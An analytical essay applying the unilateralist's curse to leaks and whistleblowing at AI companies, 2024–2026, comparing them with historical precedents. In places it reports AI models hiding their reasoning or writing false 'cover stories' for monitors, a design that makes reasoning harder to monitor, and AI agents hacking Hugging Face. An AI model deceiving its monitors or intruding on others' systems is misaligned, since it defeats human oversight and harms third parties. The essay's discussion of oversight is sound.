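Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks when people need to worry about the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should probably send it on for development, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Courts, markets and international negotiations also stop many individual mistakes from doing much damage.

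An editor can be this kind of safeguard for leaks. If a source and an editor each misjudge the harmful leak 16 per cent of the time, independently, both will misjudge it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the protection weakens if the source can keep asking other editors, since at least one of ten such editors would agree to publish 82 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that newspapers with the same secret also face the curse, because only one of them has to publish for the secret to get out.

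Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with little regulation and for new technologies. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. AI is more regulated now than in 2016, but society still has little experience of the dangers insiders are most likely to warn about.

Armstrong's argument also applies to the companies. He wrote that a large technology company that can release an innovation to huge numbers of people at once should not rely on its own first estimate of the benefits. If several companies could release a dangerous kind of model, the most optimistic one will probably release it first. An employee who leaks to stop the release may be correcting the managers' mistake or, like them, relying too much on a first estimate.

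### The leakers people remember

People usually defend individual judgment with famous examples. The LessWrong post cites Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Both did enormous good, but their cases are weak evidence of how often people who defy the rules are right. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be rarer than failures but more extreme, and therefore easier to remember.

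Suppose ten out of a hundred leaks did great good and ninety did slight harm, and people remember nine of each. Half of the remembered leaks would be good, compared with only a tenth of all the leaks. An insider who trusted his own judgment because Ellsberg's turned out well would greatly overestimate his chances of doing good. Samples drawn from lists of famous whistleblowers, like the thirty cases that Beri and Baker studied, cannot correct this bias. People also tend to forget the officials who leak for their own purposes, which makes leakers seem more conscientious than they usually are.

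Despite this bias, leaking may still do more good than harm overall. If each of the ten good leaks did ten times as much good as each bad one did harm, the benefits of the hundred together would still outweigh the harms. Famous cases also leave out most people who stayed silent, whether they wisely kept a dangerous secret or, like the officials of 1964, kept one that the public badly needed to know, so these cases are poor evidence for conformity too.

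### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The LessWrong post claims that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology. The Los Alamos physicist Theodore Hall is a counterexample. Another commenter replied that defiance may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies can do permanent harm.

An insider who is in doubt has good reason to wait, because a leaked document cannot be taken back and someone who stays silent can usually speak later. That reason holds only until the decision that the disclosure could have influenced. Ellsberg still had his documents in 1971, but he could no longer use them to prevent the escalation in Vietnam. Once an AI company publishes a hazardous model's weights, it cannot recall them, and an employee who speaks a week later can only help people prepare. If the company keeps the weights and sells access,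 it can still withdraw the model, though it cannot undo any harm already done.

The curse can also produce too much silence. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies it to people who can each block something. Suppose a warning has to pass five managers, and each stops it unless it seems to do more good than harm. Even if all five are honest, a warning worth +1 gets through only 42 per cent of the time. An insider whose warning was blocked this way should not assume that the managers' combined judgment went against it, because one manager may have stopped it.

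A high threshold for disclosure does little harm when many people know the secret, they judge it independently and one of them still has time to speak, but it does much more when only two or three people know and the release is tomorrow.

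## Disclosures from AI companies judged by the precedents

As far as the public knows, nobody has yet taken a large collection of safety documents from a frontier AI company and given it to a newspaper. Since 2024, insiders have acted on a smaller scale, leaking contracts, signing letters, resigning publicly, working with outside evaluators and talking to reporters anonymously. In some of these cases, the two sides still disagree about whether any secret got out. Ellsberg and Snowden are therefore often poor comparisons, and some minor figures from the earlier cases fit better.

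### Aschenbrenner's document and his memo

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported this for the technology news site The Information, relying on one person with knowledge of the situation. They could not establish what the researchers had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people.

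That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He said he had removed what he thought was sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also reports his claim that the document was benign. He also told Patel about a 2023 memo he had sent to members of the board, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

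When Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board, he was whistleblowing through an authorised channel, and it is hard to see what anyone could object to in that. Sending the document to outsiders was a leak if it contained anything confidential, but he wanted comments and was not trying to expose anything. Thomas Drake was in a similar position, since prosecutors charged him over papers he considered harmless. His case at least came before a judge, who could see how little of it held up. No outsider has tested OpenAI's case against Aschenbrenner or his case against OpenAI.

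His warning about security looks better supported now than it did then. In November 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five people said that colleagues had taken the complaints to senior leaders and the board, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carried the story. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems and that the shared code repository did not contain model weights, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary.

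Those five people, or the colleagues they described, seem to have raised their concerns internally for years before anyone spoke to Reuters. This fits what a reporter who covered the Snowden documents wrote in Transformer, that sources usually raise a concern informally, then try an official channel, and go to the press last.

On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is presumed innocent. The arrest gives some support to the staff who had worried about spies, though a hidden recorder would not show that a foreign state could have copied the code in 2023. It also gives OpenAI a legitimate reason to restrict access to sensitive information, which is relevant to the dismissals it made twelve days earlier.

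### The exit agreements

Several of OpenAI's safety staff left in the spring of 2024, and few explained why. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, gave his reasons. He wrote that safety "culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team was short of computing power although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's total, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and had given up equity to stay free to criticise it.

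On 17 May the news site Vox explained what he meant. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later Vox published leaked company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel the equity. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former staff from the promise.

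The Verizon order is the closest historical precedent for this leak. A reader could understand the papers in a few minutes, nobody doubted that they were authentic, and they were hard to reconcile with what the head of the organisation had just said. They did not prove that Altman had lied, because chief executives sign many things they have not read. The leak is easier to defend than most. It contained no dangerous knowledge and is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company. Whoever passed on the papers probably broke a confidentiality agreement, but that agreement was part of what the public needed to hear about.

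The leak also worked unusually fast, because OpenAI could fix the problem with a letter to its former staff and the terms hurt the researchers it was trying to recruit and keep. A leak about a danger to strangers would put much less pressure on a company.

Other companies still use contracts to keep people quiet. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir critical of the company, and Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. At an event in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Meta.

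### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
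- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

Companies could accept the first three without giving up much. Under the last, they would waive in advance their right to punish some leaks. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. These limits are close to the European rule on public disclosures. The weak point is that the person most likely to decide when the other processes have failed is the one who wants to publish.

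The letter revealed no secrets. It resembles one that Ellsberg and five RAND colleagues sent to the press in October 1969, before he leaked anything to a newspaper. Writing under their own names, they said that the United States should leave Vietnam within a year. They had worked on the war, but they quoted no classified material. Ellsberg began copying the Pentagon Papers that same month. Open dissent did not replace leaking in his case, so a company that lets employees criticize it publicly cannot assume that they won't leak.

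The effect of the "Right to Warn" letter is hard to judge. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, but the row over its contracts may have been enough to cause that. Kokotajlo, who had signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) in August that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond. Eighteen months after the letter, Karl Koch's organisation was still pressing companies to publish figures on how often staff use internal channels and what happens next. One AI company, which Koch would not name, responded to the organisation's campaign on whistleblowing systems with a cease-and-desist letter.

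### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In late August 2026 METR published its findings on the hack of the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mint reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Days later he publicly resigned, with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

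Coxon disclosed what he and his colleagues believed and leaked no documents. An employer cannot easily claim such a belief as a trade secret. His warning could not give anyone a harmful capability, and people who disagreed could say so the same day, so it needed much less justification than publishing a company's files. Its weakness was that it was a forecast, and learning that some researchers believed it would have told a sceptic little about why they did.

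Lawmakers noticed Coxon's resignation, and within two weeks the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed "pacing", meaning slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. The METR report had already come out by then, and in July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees of frontier AI companies. Coxon may have given journalists a person to write about when they wanted one, which is a real contribution but a much smaller one than changing the industry's position.

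Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project when he decided that the German threat no longer justified it, is the closest precedent for Coxon. Both men quit work they had come to think was too dangerous, but Coxon left in order to state his reasons, while Rotblat kept his to himself at the time.

Outsiders learn far less from most departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior people in safety, alignment and ethics who had left OpenAI by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment. People also leave because of a reorganisation, a better offer or exhaustion, so such a list is not necessarily a warning. The count also means little without the number who left other teams. Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that many of his former colleagues shared his fears, but even he could not speak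 for all of them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over Wang and her colleagues Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni began with how models reason. Since late 2024, leading models have worked through problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which staff can read to catch a model planning something it should not. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability to read models' reasoning, and leaders of several companies were co-authors. In the summer of 2026, some AI staff were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

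Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

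Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face intrusion and had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. He was now working for an evaluator OpenAI had invited in, while campaigning as an outsider on a subject OpenAI guarded closely. This overlap caused much of the later confusion.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a search for the source, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the leaker. The investigators examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear.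 OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

A week later the researchers published a letter to board members and the company's safety committees. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models open to monitoring and to set out clearly how staff may work with safety organisations. In a reply on 9 October, printed in The Indian Express (2026), the company's research leaders said an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said they agreed with the letter on monitoring and were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

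| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI put nothing in writing, and the reasons it gave aloud were pretexts |
| Contact with outsiders | The violations went beyond work with an evaluator | Their jobs covered all of it, and board members and executives knew about it |
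| Signal | The company had not approved the app, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| An executive's inbox, which Wang could open | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave Wang the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and she reported the sensitive email that she opened by mistake |
| The Information's story | No public accusation that the three were its source | None of them was the source |
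| Safety advocacy | It played no part | Korbak and Balesni believe it was the real reason |

No one disputes that OpenAI appointed Korbak to deal with METR, that he and Greenblatt used Signal as well as OpenAI's own system, or that the company dismissed three people who had spent months arguing for more outside scrutiny. Nobody outside has seen any information that one of them allegedly passed on.

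### Was it an unauthorised disclosure at all?

An employee who has permission to talk to an evaluator does not have permission to say anything, to anyone, by any route. OpenAI allowed Korbak to discuss the intrusion with METR. It may not have allowed him to discuss model designs, or to use Signal for either. Three different things could lie behind the phrase "mishandling sensitive information":

- The researchers said nothing confidential on Signal, and OpenAI punished them for the appearance of a leak.
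- They sent confidential material to people who were entitled to it, through an app that the company had not approved.
- They told Greenblatt about model designs that he had no right to know.

The only plain leak would be telling Greenblatt about the designs. Sending permitted material through the wrong app breaks a procedure, which a company may reasonably care about, but the recipient learns nothing the company meant to withhold. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels", which best fits a breach of procedure. OpenAI's statement to NPR that the violations went beyond the evaluator fits a leak better. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries the NPR report, says METR declined to comment.

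The disappearing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing. If careful people in Silicon Valley commonly use the setting, as Korbak says, then an innocent researcher is nearly as likely to have it switched on as a guilty one. But with the messages gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they were harmless.

The rules may also have been unclear. In the letter, the three said that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went. They said that Balesni had checked with his managers throughout and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Financial Express. OpenAI called its policies clear and promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it saw something worse than a mistake here. On 23 October, three weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI still had not said publicly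 what that was.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to stay silent. Employers seldom discuss individual dismissals, and a company that believes someone leaked a design can hardly publish the design to prove it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, suggests a less flattering reason: OpenAI looked worse in 2024 after Aschenbrenner could repeat exactly what it had told him. Outsiders cannot tell which is the real reason, just as they could not check the NSA's claims of secret harm. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with specific concerns. It would be better for someone independent to read the investigators' file.

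Many people immediately concluded that OpenAI was punishing whistleblowers. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said so on the day the news broke and promised to demand an explanation, Common Dreams reported. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, points out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary accord promising independent auditors. These are fair grounds for suspicion. In January, OpenAI had also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she calls "absolutely false", and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

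However, OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open criticism. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. If the company had wanted to silence him, it could have acted sooner. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a post in which Balesni partly hoped for a more mundane explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That may be right, since an investigator looking for a leak about monitoring would naturally begin with the people who talked about monitoring most, whether or not anyone wanted to get rid of them.

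The FBI did something similar after the 2005 story about warrantless surveillance, when it searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, who had complained about Trailblazer. Based on public information, the three researchers look more like these four than like Ellsberg or Snowden, because they say they disclosed nothing they should not have. The resemblance would no longer hold if OpenAI could show that one of them disclosed a design.

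Whoever did talk to The Information made the clearest unauthorised disclosure of the autumn, but it is hard to judge. The story contained evidence of danger, since a model that shows less of its thinking is harder to supervise. It also gave rivals a hint that a particular approach worked. Pachocki himself worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and such a leak could help to start one. The public gained little time from the leak, because within days OpenAI released Astra with a paper in which it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor.

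### Evaluators as recipients

If the three had wanted to blow the whistle, METR would have been an obvious place to go. Its staff can understand a technical warning, can sometimes check it against the company's own records, and will not publish dangerous technical details. Frank Barnaby and Theodore Taylor did the same job when they checked Vanunu's account of Israel's nuclear arsenal.

METR's report may also have had more effect than any leak from an AI company. It revealed the scale of the intrusion, and the Wall Street Journal credits it with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. OpenAI had authorised the inquiry, but it disclosed its own part in the attack only after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced the breach. Hugging Face's announcement therefore started the process, rather than any openness on OpenAI's part.

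Unlike Barnaby, who did not depend on Israel for access, an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. Like Senator Fulbright's aide in 1970, METR has to worry that publishing too much would end its access, and it has less standing to resist. OpenAI's head of research and safety wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from the evaluators during the Hugging Face inquiry, while Korbak argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. An evaluator also cannot stop a release. It can advise, publish what its contract allows, or withdraw.

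Anthropic reasonably keeps model architectures from METR because it thinks they are especially likely to leak. But a model's design can itself be the hazard, as Balesni and Korbak thought it was, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not explain it fully to the METR evaluator in the next room. Anthropic and METR could agree to let a named person at METR hear about designs under stricter rules.

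Clear rules on how staff and evaluators communicate would also help. If both used one approved channel and the evaluator kept the record, an employee whom the company accused of leaking could show what they had written. A channel that managers could read at will would be much worse, since few people would criticise their managers in it.

Korbak said in October that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but at least some of them probably were afraid. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That had not happened by 22 October, when OpenAI announced the results of its pilot with METR and Redwood.

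### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

On 24 November, Axios published a report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, that they had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some staff wanted to stop training new ones. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the humans monitoring them.

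Testimony of this kind is good evidence that a serious argument was going on inside both companies, because the sources were describing opinions they held or had heard. It is weaker evidence of how many employees agreed. If Wang's guess about the July letter is right, frontier AI companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, so the two dozen sources are less than 0.2 per cent of them. Those willing to talk to a reporter may also not be typical. The July letter is better evidence of how widespread the worry is, though its signatories asked for a slowdown and did not describe any particular model.

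The claims about what the models did are the hardest to assess. Suppose each source's account is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If ten sources had each seen a separate test, their accounts together would favour the claim by about a thousand to one (2^10 = 1,024). If all ten had heard about the same test in the same meeting, their accounts would favour it by only two to one. A reader who knows only the number of sources cannot tell which situation applies. Knowing how many of them had read the logs themselves would help.

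The companies' replies give some support. In the answers Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that the models were hard to control. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and mentioned that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. But a company may not mind much when a newspaper reports that its secret models are very powerful, so the lack of a denial is weaker evidence than it would be if the story were only embarrassing.

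One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a prediction, and it would not become a finding even if many anonymous people agreed with it, so a reader who doubts it needs to know the researcher's reasons.

News stories without documents usually change little. USA Today's 2006 story about the NSA's phone records also relied on unnamed sources, and little changed until the Guardian published a court order. The sources at the AI companies may have avoided documents for good reasons, since a document can identify whoever copied it and may contain dangerous information. Leaking without documents is safest for everyone involved, including the companies, which can carry on as before. A regulator who takes the report seriously would have to obtain the test records by other means.

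### The cases side by side

The first table shows what each person did and what happened as a result. "Inside first" means someone raised the problem within the company before outsiders heard about it.

| Case | Material and recipient | Inside first? | Danger in the material itself | Result and known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | A security memo to the board, and a planning document to three researchers | Yes, for the memo | Little, on his account | OpenAI dismissed him; no public evidence of harm |
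| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Company contracts to Vox | Unclear | None | OpenAI dropped the terms within days; no known harm to outsiders |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | An open letter without secrets | Some signatories had tried | None | Hard to separate from the row over contracts |
| The Astra story, September 2026 | A claim about a model's design, to The Information | Unknown | Some, for rivals | A search for the source; any help to rivals is unproven |
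| Coxon, September 2026 | A public warning without documents | Unclear | None | Wide attention, alongside METR's report and the staff letter |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Messages to an outside researcher; OpenAI has not said what was wrong with them | Yes, for months | Unknown | OpenAI dismissed all three; Korbak reports fear among staff |
| Security complaints, November 2026 | Accounts by five people to Reuters | Yes, for years | Slight | OpenAI had already begun to tighten security |
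| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Accounts by more than two dozen people to Axios | Yes, in internal debates | Very little | No clear change by December |

The second gives a provisional verdict on each, which new evidence could easily change.

| Case | Does it seem justified? | Closest historical case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The memo, clearly; the document depends on its contents | Thomas Drake | No court examined the accusation, and Aschenbrenner never risked prison |
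| Exit agreements | Yes | The Verizon order | The terms hurt the company's own staff, who had the power to make it change them |
| "Right to Warn" | Yes, and it needed little justification | The RAND letter of 1969 | Ellsberg and his colleagues all gave their names, and they asked for a new policy, not for protection |
| The Astra story | Doubtful, since OpenAI soon published the main safety point itself | The 2005 story on warrantless surveillance | The government had no plan to reveal its programme, and the story taught rivals no method |
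| Coxon | Yes, as an honest statement of opinion | Joseph Rotblat | Rotblat left quietly |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Nobody outside can say, because it is unclear that they disclosed anything improper | Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark | OpenAI says it found real violations, and two of the three did exchange messages with the man it suspected |
| Security complaints | Probably, after years of trying inside | The Trailblazer complaint | An inspector general checked that complaint, and nobody comparable has checked this one |
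| Unreleased models | Probably, because the subject is grave and the risk of harm small | USA Today's phone records story of 2006 | Phone companies denied that story, while the AI companies accepted part of this one |
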